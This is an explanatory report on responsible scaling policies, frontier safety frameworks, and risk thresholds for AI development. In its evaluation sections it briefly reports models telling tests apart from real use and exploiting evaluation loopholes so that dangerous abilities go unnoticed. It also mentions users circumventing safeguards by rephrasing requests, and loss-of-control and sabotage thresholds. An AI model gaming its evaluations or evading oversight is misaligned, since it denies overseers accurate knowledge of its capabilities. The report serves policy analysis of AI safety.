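# Responsible scaling of AI: what the term requires from governments and firms

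## The three meanings of scaling AI

Responsible scaling is an approach to artificial intelligence (AI) in which a developer builds or releases a more capable system only when there is evidence that the risks are under control. The phrase comes from the safety policies of the few firms that train the most advanced models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its policy the Responsible Scaling Policy. Other firms use other titles, and the general term is frontier safety framework. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, an evidence review that governments commissioned after a 2023 summit, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) counted twelve companies that published or updated such a framework in 2025. Managers and officials have since begun to speak of scaling AI responsibly when they introduce AI tools into offices, hospitals and public services.

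"Scaling" AI can refer to growth in three things. The first is the capability of models. The second is the deployment of a given model, which grows when the model gets more users, more tools or more freedom to act. The third is adoption, the spread of AI use among people, firms and public bodies. A rule that works well for one kind of growth may do nothing for the others.

### Capability, deployment and adoption

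Capability means what a model can do. A model is a very large mathematical function, loosely inspired by the networks of neurons in a brain. Developers train it rather than write it by hand. During training, computers run through a huge number of examples of text, images or other data, and an algorithm corrects the model's mistakes by adjusting its weights, which are the strengths of the connections inside the network. For practical purposes the weights are the model, since anyone who has a copy of them can run it and alter it.

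Developers can raise a model's capability in several ways. They can put more data and more computing power ("compute") into pre-training, the first stage, which according to Bengio and colleagues takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. They can improve post-training, the refinement that follows, for instance by rewarding the model for correct answers to mathematics or programming problems that a computer can check. They can also let a finished model compute for longer before it answers, writing out intermediate steps. By the end of 2025, a growing share of the gains came from post-training and from extra compute at the time of use. Building a leading system from scratch still costs hundreds of millions of dollars, which is one reason frontier safety frameworks apply to so few firms.

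Deployment means putting a model to use. Developers usually build a system around a model, with an interface, filters for harmful content and connections to other software. ChatGPT, for example, is a system built around GPT models. A model's deployment can grow a great deal without any further training. Its developer may open it to more customers, connect it to a web browser or a company's email, or let it carry out long chains of actions without asking for approval. Engineers call a system that pursues a goal through such tools, with little supervision, an agent. Deployment also includes use by the developer's own staff, which is called internal deployment. This can go on for months before anyone outside the company has access, and outsiders may never get it.

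Adoption depends on habits, budgets and infrastructure as much as on technology. Bengio and colleagues estimate that at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week by the end of 2025. More than half the population used AI in some countries, but the share was probably below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. A government that sets a national target for AI use is trying to raise adoption, and it can succeed with models that are years old.

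An invented example shows how capability, adoption and deployment can grow separately. Suppose a developer trains a model much stronger than anything on sale and keeps it in-house, where two hundred engineers use it to write code and run experiments. Capability has risen sharply at the developer, but adoption there has hardly changed. In the same month, a hospital group gives 10,000 staff an assistant built on an older model to summarise notes and draft discharge letters. This greatly increases the group's adoption without any increase in capability. Deployment has grown in both places, though the developer's model reaches only a small group of expert users. If the hospital group later lets the assistant order blood tests by itself, deployment grows again, with the same model and the same staff.

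The dangers differ just as much. At the developer, a thief could copy the weights, or the model could do damage on the company's own computers, before any customer or regulator had heard of the model. At the hospital group, the more likely danger is that a tired doctor signs a discharge letter containing an invented dosage. Each organisation would learn almost nothing about its own dangers from a check suited to the other, such as a test of whether the model can help make a pathogen or an audit of discharge letters.

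### Frontier models, evaluations and safeguards

A frontier model is a general-purpose model that matches or exceeds the most capable models available at the time, which is close to the definition in the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023). A model can fall behind the frontier without changing, because somebody trains a better one, as happened with the hospital group's assistant. Falling behind does not make a model safer, because if it could help a criminal write malicious code when it was new, it still can.

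An evaluation tests what a model can do or what it tends to do, and these require different methods. Evaluators can test whether a model is able to break into a computer network by giving it a practice network with known flaws and seeing how far it gets. To test whether it tends to overstep its instructions, they have to set up a situation in which overstepping would be useful and watch what it does.

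A safeguard is a measure that lowers risk, such as a filter that blocks dangerous requests, a limit on who gets access, or security that prevents theft of the model's weights. Developers usually combine several because none is fully reliable. Bengio and colleagues report that users can still sometimes get harmful output from a model by rephrasing a request or breaking it into small steps. Most safeguards also depend on the developer controlling the weights. Once a developer publishes them for anyone to download, nobody can recall them, and users can remove the protections far more easily.

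A developer cannot learn everything a model will be able to do by evaluating it once, at the end of training. Developers choose the data, the objective and the amount of compute, but they cannot specify the abilities that result, and researchers understand the inner workings of models too poorly to identify those abilities by inspecting the weights. New abilities sometimes appear without warning. Capability can also rise after the last test, when somebody connects the model to new tools, gives it more time to compute or trains it further. Further training can require little data. Some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples drawn from a stronger one.

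Many of the tests are out of date, and sometimes their questions were already in a model's training data. Bengio and colleagues also found that it had become more common for models to distinguish a test from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so that a dangerous ability could go unnoticed until after release. An apparent leap between two tests may therefore be real, or it may be an old ability that the earlier test missed, and either is equally unwelcome to someone deciding whether to release the model.

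### The risks at issue

Frontier safety frameworks concentrate on a few severe risks, and misuse is the easiest to understand. A model that can explain laboratory procedures to a student might also explain them to someone who wants a biological weapon. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop such weapons. Cyberattacks raise a similar worry. In one competition, an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, a skill useful both for repairing software and for attacking it. Bengio and colleagues considered it unclear whether attackers or defenders would benefit more.

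Loss of control does not require a malicious user. The term covers scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and nobody has a clear way to regain it. Bengio and colleagues, using evidence up to December 2025, judged that existing systems lacked the capabilities for this but were improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously. Autonomy is among the capabilities that have improved most since then.

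Very fast automated AI research is the least familiar of the severe risks and, in late 2026, perhaps the most pressing. If AI systems do much of the work of making better AI systems, capability could grow faster than anyone can test it or design safeguards for it. The best public evidence is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR had extensive access to the company and estimated that capability there had been advancing about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, with AI probably responsible for most of the acceleration. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), a summary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, puts the range at about 1.3 to 3 times the old rate (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement). Outsiders cannot check the finding properly because Anthropic redacted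 most of the evidence that METR considered most informative.

Doubling the rate of AI progress requires much more than twice the research labour, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Capability depends on training compute and on the quality of the algorithms. If compute grows no faster than before, the algorithms have to improve at more than twice their old rate, and Cotra takes two to three times as a reasonable guess. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If these matter equally, the rate of discovery rises with the square root of labour, so discovering algorithms two to three times as fast takes four to nine times the labour. Easy ideas also run out sooner at the higher speed, which brings the estimate to about ten. On this estimate, AI lets each researcher do roughly ten days' work in a day.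 Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, calls the figure very uncertain, and the equal weighting of labour and compute is a simplifying assumption. Anthropic's staff have informally put their own speed-up at about twelvefold, which gives the estimate some support.

A hospital manager is more likely to worry about the harms common in workplaces. These are fabricated facts, faulty code, bad advice and automation bias, the tendency of people to trust a system's output without checking it properly. Models also perform worse in languages scarce in their training data, so the same tool may serve some patients less well than others. In medicine, Bengio and colleagues found that AI systems could beat physicians at diagnosis in some simulated settings but were not reliable enough for real clinical work. These harms can come from older models, not just frontier ones, and wider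 adoption multiplies the errors.

### How capable models are in late 2026

The most widely quoted measure of capability is METR's time horizon. METR pays skilled professionals to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve relating the human time to the model's chance of success. The model's time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. A horizon of two hours means the model succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a person two hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that this does not mean the model works for two hours (it usually finishes several times faster than a person) or that it can do any two-hour job.

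Progress on this measure has been very fast. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), put OpenAI's o3, a leading model of that spring, at about 110 minutes and found that horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. In May 2026 METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities that matter for AI research were growing fast and becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), this update adds tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, and the doubling time on METR's earlier chart was four months. Horizons that double every seven months grow a little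 more than threefold in a year, compared with eightfold if they double every four months.

The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than the individual figures. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the blogger ErnestScribbler reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The horizons are also hard to forecast. In January 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours, Cotra guessed that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. The next model in the same series had a horizon of about twelve hours, and in March Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the guess looked much too low. The twelve-hour estimate had a wide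 95% confidence interval, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to test such a model.

Progress has been less dramatic on tasks that can't be checked automatically. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found the recent acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where automatic checking makes training easier. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that when Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work, none met the standard it expects of employees. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America, although the newest models had moved from clearly below METR's bar to borderline above it within a year. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with data from OpenAI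 and Google on the work their models do inside the two companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

Naam's comparison is a good reason not to use a time horizon to forecast what an assistant will manage in an office. It gives developers much less reason to relax, because an intruder either gets into a network or does not, which makes hacking similar to the work on which models are improving fastest.

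### Which meaning the policies intend

When developers and governments write about "responsible scaling", they usually mean scaling capability, including decisions about deploying each stronger model. The UK government said in 2023 that responsible capability scaling was not designed for systems below the frontier. "Scaling AI responsibly" usually refers to adoption, including the wider deployment of existing models. In the first sense, the developer in the example needs a responsible scaling policy even if it never sells its new model. The hospital group doesn't need one because it trains no models, but before it gives an assistant to 10,000 people, it needs to know how often the letters are wrong and who will catch the mistakes.

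## The definition of responsible capability scaling

The UK government introduced the term "responsible capability scaling" in October 2023, but the idea is slightly older. METR, then named ARC Evals, had been discussing "responsible scaling policies" (RSPs) with developers and others. Anthropic adopted the first RSP on 19 September 2023 and credited METR with originating the framework behind it. METR published its own explanation of RSPs a week later.

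According to METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), a developer uses an RSP to state what level of capability it can handle safely with its current protective measures, and under what conditions it would be too dangerous to keep deploying its models, or to keep making them more capable, until those measures improve. METR wanted every policy to explain what the developer would have to observe to conclude that continuing is unsafe (limits), what protective measures it needs (protections), how it will catch warning signs early (evaluation), whether it is prepared to pause (response), and how outsiders can tell that it is keeping its word (accountability). METR used "scaling" broadly, to include better tools, prompts and fine-tuning.

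Anthropic (2023) limited its policy to catastrophes, which it defined as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that an AI model directly causes and that would not have happened without it. The company sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the US government's biosafety levels for dangerous biological materials. ASL-1 was for systems that plainly pose no catastrophic risk, such as a chess program. Anthropic put Claude 2, its model at the time, in ASL-2 because it showed early signs of dangerous knowledge but did not yet add much to what a search engine could provide. An ASL-3 model would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or show early signs of being able to copy itself and operate without human help.

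Each level had two sets of safeguards. Containment measures dealt with the danger of merely possessing a model, mainly the theft of its weights, and Anthropic had to have them ready before it trained a model of that level. Deployment measures dealt with the danger of using the model, whether by the company's staff or its customers. Anthropic promised to pause scaling or delay new models if it became able to scale faster than it could meet these requirements.

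By then, British ministers were also using the phrase "responsible scaling". Before hosting the first AI Safety Summit on 1 and 2 November 2023, the UK asked leading developers to publish their policies in nine areas of safety, listing responsible capability scaling first. The UK government published links to the answers of seven firms: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic offered its RSP as its answer and argued that the threat of a pause gives a developer a direct reason to solve safety problems, since solving them allows scaling to resume.

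### The seven practices

The UK government published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* on 27 October 2023, partly to help people judge what the firms had written. Under responsible capability scaling it listed seven practices for a developer:

1. Assess the risks before developing a model and again before deploying it, and keep monitoring afterwards. The assessment should take in unlikely but severe harms, and should draw on tests, experience with earlier models and expert forecasts. It should also count the model's benefits. Fine-tuning the model or giving it new tools may call for a fresh assessment.
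2. Set risk thresholds in advance. The developer decides, for example, how much extra risk of cyberattacks or fraud would make a release unacceptable, and ties that limit to things people can observe. Several observers with the same information should agree on whether a model has crossed it. The developer should consult outsiders about the limit, since much of the risk falls on them.
3. Commit in advance to specific safeguards at each threshold, then assess the residual risk once they are in place. The developer tells the government when a model reaches a threshold and again before deployment.
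4. Fit the safeguards to the stage. Further training, small-scale internal use, public release, access to tools and publication of the weights each carry different risks. Some models may need strong security before even the developer's staff use them. Small or reversible deployments should come before large or irreversible ones.
5. Prepare to pause training or cut back access if a model reaches a threshold before the agreed safeguards are ready. This includes warning customers that they may lose access and planning how to limit the disruption.
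6. Tell the government and other AI companies how the firm assesses and reduces risk, including which tests it runs and who is involved. The developer should consider publishing a summary with sensitive details removed.
7. Hold people inside the firm accountable and let outsiders verify the process. The board might approve the policy, named individuals might answer for key decisions, and independent auditors might check the records.

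These practices depend on one another. A developer that prepares to pause but sets no threshold will not know when to pause, and one that sets a threshold without agreeing on safeguards will have to improvise when a model reaches it. Yet the government called the document a "potential menu", wrote that nobody should read it as policy "that must be enacted", and left firms to judge which practices suited them. A firm could therefore share its risk assessments, make no preparations to pause, and still claim to be following the government's advice. The document was also meant only for the few firms at the frontier.

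### The conditional rule

METR, Anthropic and the UK government all describe the same conditional rule, though in different words. If a model reaches capability C, the developer takes the next step only when safeguards S are in place and the residual risk is acceptable. Otherwise it holds. If R is the residual risk and r is the most the developer will accept, the rule permits a step when

not C, or (S and R ≤ r).

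Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) comes close to this definition in its summary, where the company promises not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk below acceptable levels.

Under this rule, developers may proceed by default and need no special safeguards while C is absent. Nobody can observe C directly, only the result of a test, so a test that misses a dangerous ability lets the developer continue. METR also acknowledged that tests that constantly give false alarms would stop developers for no good reason, and it was not sure that anyone could build tests that avoid both errors.

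The two conditions in the brackets are separate. A developer can install every safeguard it promised and still find that the risk is too high, because it chose the safeguards before it knew what the model could do. The UK government therefore asked for a second assessment after the safeguards are in place.

S also depends on whether the next step is deployment or further development. METR gave the example of a model that could help people make biological weapons. The developer needs to stop users, including its own employees, from getting that help, and to keep malicious actors from stealing the weights. If it can't stop misuse, it must not deploy the model, even internally. If it can't protect the weights, it must secure them as well as it can and develop no more models with such capabilities until its security improves.

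The rule binds a developer only if it specifies four things in advance: the capability, the safeguards, the test and who decides. If any of these is left open, the developer can settle it later in whatever way allows development to continue. Anthropic's first policy, for example, fixed some of them much more firmly than others.

Anthropic specified both the capability and the test for autonomy. A model would reach ASL-3 if it succeeded at 50% of a published list of tasks, and an outsider with access to the model could have checked the score. For misuse, a model would reach ASL-3 if it "substantially" increased the risk compared with search engines and textbooks. Anthropic was still developing the misuse tests with biosecurity experts, so two honest people could disagree about whether a model had reached ASL-3.

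The ASL-3 safeguards were fairly specific. Security had to make it unlikely that hackers without a state's resources could steal the weights. Leading experts also had to try to get the model to help cause a catastrophe, probably for dozens of hours on each topic, and the model could be deployed only if they failed. Anthropic had not yet defined the capabilities or safeguards for ASL-4, but it committed to defining the level before training an ASL-3 model. It compared this approach to "building the airplane while flying it". The delay was sensible, since any definition written in 2023 would probably have been wrong, but it meant that the firmest commitments covered the models that were closest to being built and least dangerous.

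Anthropic's policy required the board to approve any changes to it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, another of the company's governing bodies. A Responsible Scaling Officer had to report to both every quarter. But when a test produced a warning, Anthropic itself judged whether the test was overly strict. If it decided so, it could write new tests, amend the policy and resume training. Some such procedure is unavoidable while the tests are immature, but it lets the company that stands to lose from a pause decide whether the warning was false.

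### The Seoul commitments and the published frameworks

On 21 May 2024, at a summit hosted by the UK and South Korea, sixteen companies accepted a version of the rule in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Nine were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu AI from China. MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia, Magic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.AI joined in February 2025, bringing the total to twenty.

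In *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), reproduced by the policy archive AGORA, each company agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". It had to explain how it chose the thresholds, give examples of situations that would cross them, and make it possible to assess whether a model had crossed them. It would continue developing and deploying a model only if it judged that the residual risk would stay below the thresholds. "In the extreme", if no safeguards could keep the risk below them, it would not develop or deploy the model at all.

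The Seoul agreement is stronger on holding than the UK paper of 2023, in which the government only suggested that firms prepare to pause. It is looser on capability. METR and Anthropic began with a capability and asked what safeguards it required, while the Seoul signatories could define their thresholds by capability, estimated risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which people would use the model. In the terms of the rule, the signatories promised to set r and respect it, but they left C, S and the test to each company. They were to take advice from "trusted actors", including their home governments "as appropriate", and the agreement was voluntary.

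When companies made their commitments at the AI Seoul Summit, METR's founder Beth Barnes welcomed their agreement to set "red lines", while the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio added that a voluntary commitment would have to be accompanied by regulation (UK government, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*). At the same summit, 27 countries agreed to develop shared risk thresholds (UK government, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul*).

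The companies were supposed to publish their frameworks before the next summit, in France in February 2025. By late 2025, twelve of the twenty had published one. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had published nothing of the kind: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. All three Chinese signatories are among them. IBM had summarised its existing practices and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices, but METR counted neither among the twelve.

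METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024, updated December 2025) compares the twelve frameworks and identifies nine elements.

| Element | Frameworks that include it (of 12) |
|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Safeguards on deployment | 12 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Testing designed to bring out a model's full capabilities | 7 |
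| Timing and frequency of evaluations | 9 |
| Accountability | 12 |
| A process for updating the policy | 12 |

Six frameworks have all nine elements: those of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, G42, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Every company promised safeguards, accountability and future updates, but these promises alone commit a company to little. Fewer companies included the elements that could stop a project or reveal that it should stop. For instance, Amazon and xAI set conditions for halting deployment but not development, and Cohere set conditions for neither.

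The counts also make the frameworks look more alike than they are. Microsoft wrote that it would pause both development and deployment if it found a risk it could not sufficiently reduce. Naver wrote that "in theory" there might be cases where a company should not deploy a system. METR counted both as conditions for halting deployment. It also counted xAI's numerical limits, one of which allowed deployment if a model was dishonest less than half the time on a particular test. That limit is easy to check but seems too lenient. At OpenAI, the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision to deploy and may accept any remaining risk.

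A framework can also change quickly. METR's comparison used version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy. METR's *Published company policies* now lists nine versions, from 1.0 to 3.4, five of them from 2026.

### Principles, moratoriums and product safety

METR presented responsible scaling policies (RSPs) as a way to move developers from broad principles to specific commitments. A company can publish principles such as fairness, transparency and caution without saying what would make it stop. A promise to take biological risks seriously is only a principle until the developer names the test, the result that would worry it and what it will then do. Principles also cover much that RSPs leave out. Anthropic said explicitly that its RSP was separate from its work on bias, misinformation and privacy, so a firm could follow an RSP perfectly and still sell a biased product.

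A general moratorium differs from responsible scaling in where it puts the burden of proof. It stops development until somebody shows that the next advance is safe, whereas responsible scaling lets development continue until somebody finds a dangerous capability, and only then requires the developer to show that its safeguards are adequate. Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR with the framing of its 2023 proposal, described a broad pause in *We're not ready* (2023). It would cover work to push general AI capabilities beyond the state of the art, production of the hardware most useful for large training runs, and significant improvements in algorithms. The pause would end when it was clear how to advance some distance with negligible risk of catastrophe, then resume before anyone went further. Karnofsky thought it plausible that this sequence of pauses and small advances should last decades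 or more.

METR hoped that this approach would appeal both to people who wanted a moratorium and to people who thought it too early to worry. Development would halt if dangerous capabilities appeared and continue otherwise. METR added the condition that the evaluations be sufficiently accurate, and anyone who doubts that they are has little reason to accept the approach.

In ordinary product safety, the manufacturer usually knows a product's purpose and roughly how it can fail before selling it. Anthropic asked readers to imagine that each new car model had some chance of spontaneously gaining a dangerous power, such as supersonic speed. Brake tests designed for last year's car would not reveal it. Responsible scaling also starts earlier than a product safety check, because an AI model can be dangerous before it goes on sale. Anthropic based its scheme on biosafety levels, but the highest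 of those cover pathogens that already exist, whereas nobody had yet built an ASL-4 model.

### The dispute over the name and the design

Some of the sharpest early criticism of RSPs came from people at least as worried about AI as the policies' designers. Campaigners were calling for a pause in AI development when Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had helped draft the company's policy, argued for RSPs in *RSPs are pauses done right* (evhub, 14 October 2023). Hubinger argued that anyone who wants a pause rather than a permanent stop must have some idea of what would end it, and should ask for that condition to be included in an RSP. He also argued that companies and governments would find it easier to give up possible future gains than present ones, and that once enough companies had made voluntary commitments, governments could turn them into law and bind the rest.

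Siméon Campos, who worked on technical standards for AI, replied eleven days later in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (simeon_c, 2023), a title that echoed Hubinger's. He objected first to the name, because "responsible scaling" assumes that scaling will continue before anyone has run a test. He proposed "Voluntary Safety Commitments" instead. His complaint is fair about the impression the phrase gives, but less fair about METR's proposal. METR had written that a policy might require an indefinite pause for a model that could cause human extinction or automate AI research.

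Campos's objections to the design are harder to answer. In standard risk management, an organisation first decides what likelihood and severity of harm it will tolerate. It then searches systematically for risks, estimates them, reduces them to within that limit, and monitors and reports the results. The US nuclear regulator, for example, requires reactor designs to have a calculated core damage frequency of no more than once in 10,000 years. RSPs began with particular capabilities and gave no such number. Anthropic wrote that an ASL-3 model was "unlikely" to survive on its own in the outside world, and Campos pointed out that it matters greatly whether that means one chance in ten or one in a thousand. METR's team had proposed a threshold at which a model makes most people with a life-sciences degree about as good at developing a bioweapon as specialists with doctorates. Campos asked whether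 it would be acceptable if the model did this for only 10% of them, which is impossible to judge without a tolerable level of risk.

Campos also objected that RSPs included no systematic search for unforeseen risks, although major nuclear accidents had surprised the engineers. His other objection was to METR's allowance for an exception that let a developer continue if its competitors were more dangerous. He called this the "white knight clause" and thought it fatal to any commitment.

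An obvious objection to demanding numbers is that nobody knew how to calculate them. Campos's own figures illustrate the difficulty. He asked forecasters and AI safety researchers he knew for the annual probability that an ASL-3 system would cause human extinction, and reported answers ranging from above 1% to 5%. This informal poll is weak evidence, and he did not say how many people he asked. But he observed that nuclear engineers in the 1970s also began with poorly understood risks and improved their estimates through practice. An RSP may let a developer continue even if it cannot estimate the danger, but he thought such a developer had failed to show that it should proceed.

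In a comment the next day, Hubinger agreed that existing RSPs were insufficient, but said the real disagreement was over whether enacting them would make better regulation easier to pass later. He thought it would, because AI's growing economic importance would keep giving governments new chances to act. Campos expected dangerous systems to arrive before governments could revise weak rules, and he feared that policymakers would mistake those rules for adequate ones.

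METR's team shared some of that fear. Paul Christiano, the source of many ideas in METR's proposal, had written in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023) that voluntary policies were no substitute for regulation. On 26 October, METR revised its post to say the same, after readers worried that it implied otherwise.

Hubinger and Campos have both since been partly right. California now requires large developers to publish a frontier safety framework and comply with it, roughly the path from voluntary policy to law that Hubinger predicted. But the law lets developers define their own thresholds, and few frameworks state a tolerable probability of harm. Anthropic also moved away from its firm promise to pause when it rewrote its policy in February 2026, which supports Campos's doubts about commitments that a company can amend.

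Karnofsky, who by then worked at Anthropic and had led that rewrite, said in 2026 that he had wanted three things from RSPs in 2023. The first was pressure on companies, since a developer that has publicly named the safeguards it needs will be embarrassed to fall short and so will work harder to build them. The second was a testbed for governments, so that they could regulate with practices companies had already tried. The third was shared knowledge of which capabilities are dangerous and what might be done about them. He said a substantial voluntary pause was not a core goal. He had an interest in saying so, because critics were attacking Anthropic for loosening its promise to pause. METR's original post does support the first two aims, but in it METR also asked whether a developer was prepared to pause, and Anthropic put its promise to do so in bold type.

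## Risk thresholds and the tests behind them

A responsible scaling policy depends on thresholds, the points at which a developer has to start treating a model differently. A threshold can apply to the computing power that goes into a model, to the model's capabilities, or to the harm people expect from it. Computing power is by far the easiest of these to measure, while expected harm, the one that matters, is by far the hardest.

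### Computing power, capability and risk

A compute threshold is based on the number of arithmetic operations in a training run. Ten thousand chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second and running at 40% of capacity, perform about 3.5 × 10^25 operations in 100 days. A developer can calculate this number before training starts, and an outsider can check it roughly from the number of chips and the electricity bill. Legislators like compute thresholds for this reason. The European Union has set one at 10^25 operations and California has set one at 10^26.

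Training compute is a weak measure of danger, however. Two training runs of the same size can produce very different models, and better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given ability. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, in two years a developer can match a model at today's threshold with a ninth of the compute, and so stay well below the threshold. A count of training operations can also leave out the extra compute a model uses when it answers. A compute threshold is therefore useful for choosing which models to test, but it is a poor substitute for the tests themselves.

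A capability threshold describes something a model can do, such as guiding a novice through the production of a known pathogen, which is much closer to the harm. Evaluators need suitable tasks, people with the right expertise and enough time to get the model's best performance, and they can still overestimate or underestimate what it can do. Danger also depends on how a model is deployed. A model with expert knowledge of viruses poses a much smaller risk in a locked laboratory with six users than in a public chatbot.

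A risk threshold is a limit on expected harm. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) give the example of a rule that an AI system must not add more than a set number of percentage points to the likelihood that cybercriminals cause a given amount of damage. They consider such thresholds more principled than capability thresholds but harder to evaluate reliably.

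A hypothetical calculation shows how hard it is to judge whether a model exceeds a risk threshold. Suppose that 100 groups a year try to release a dangerous pathogen, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of succeeding, and that a new model doubles the chance for the half who use it. The expected number of releases rises from 0.1 to 0.15 a year. A government that tolerates an increase of at most 0.01 would forbid the model. But if only ten groups are trying, and the model raises the chance by a tenth for the half who use it, the increase is 0.0005, well below the limit. Nobody has good enough data to choose between these two sets of assumptions.

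Koessler and colleagues recommend a compromise in which a company first decides how much risk is tolerable, uses that to set its capability thresholds, and then relies mainly on those thresholds to make decisions. They add that regulators ultimately have the most legitimacy to decide how much risk is tolerable. Most developers have set capability thresholds without first deciding this, which was Campos's complaint about the early policies.

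### The thresholds of three developers

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4*, which took effect on 8 July 2026, contains four thresholds. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels, High and Critical, for each category of risk it tracks. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework calls its thresholds critical capability levels. The table paraphrases the main thresholds.

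| | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Known weapons: significant help to people with basic technical training. Novel weapons: the model can stand in for a scarce, world-leading specialist | High: meaningful help to novices in making known weapons. Critical: lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the process without people | Help to attackers with low to medium resources, enough to add severe expected harm |
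| Cyberattacks | No threshold in the policy | High: removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks. Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended systems unaided | Help with high-impact attacks, enough to add severe expected harm |
| Automated AI research | The model can replace the company's researchers and engineers, or AI progress doubles in speed through automation | High: like giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer. Critical: fully automated research, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | AI use makes progress substantially faster than in the past, or a model can do the work of any AI research team at Google at similar cost |
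| Models acting against their developers | The model is trusted and capable enough that damaging sabotage is plausible | No threshold at either level | Exploratory threshold for reasoning that could undermine human control |

The developers agree much more on the dangers than on where to set thresholds. If AI tripled the speed of progress at all three companies, Anthropic would have passed its threshold for AI research. OpenAI would probably have reached its High level long before, but would still be short of the fivefold speed-up at its Critical level. Google DeepMind would have to decide whether threefold is "substantial". Google DeepMind's weapons and cyber thresholds also refer to expected harm, so evaluators cannot tell from a test score whether a model has reached them without some assumption about who the attackers are and how many there are.

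A threshold also needs a baseline for measuring how much a model helps. OpenAI compares the help its models give novices with the help available from 2021 tools. For novel weapons, Anthropic's baseline is a hypothetical world in which the best AI models are those of 2023. The baseline should be fixed. If a developer compared each model only with its previous one or a competitor's, each might add too little help to reach the threshold, however much the increases added up to over time.

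Anthropic's novel-weapons threshold concerns a team of attackers with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities, seeking a weapon at least as destructive as COVID-19. A model crosses the threshold if the team can use it in place of a type of specialist that numbers only in the hundreds worldwide. This threshold is clear, but it is hard to think of a safe test for it.

### Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research

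Anthropic worries about automated research in any field where sudden progress could threaten international security, including energy, robotics and weapons. For now it tests only for automated AI research, which suits the strengths of its models and is easier to assess. Fast progress in AI could also lead models to cross all the other thresholds in quick succession.

The company can reach this threshold by either of two routes. On the substitution route, its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The acceleration route concerns the pace of progress, and it has three conditions:

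1. Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve twice as fast as they would without significant help from AI. It has to compare the pace with the rate it would have expected and also with the fastest rate it has actually seen over at least three generations of models.
2. Automation of research or engineering plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. More staff or more chips would not count.
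3. If the trend continued, it would probably lead to even greater acceleration.

"Twice as fast" is easy to misread because AI progress multiplies. Anthropic gives an example in which developers use three times as much compute each year and algorithms become three times as efficient. Together these give 3 × 3 = 9 times as much "effective" compute, meaning compute adjusted for the quality of the algorithms. At double the rate, one year brings as much progress as two ordinary years. Two ordinary years bring 9 × 9 = 81 times as much effective compute, so the doubled rate is 81 times a year and not 18. In general, if effective compute normally grows by a factor of g each year, and progress runs at k times its normal speed, then

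growth in one year = g^k.

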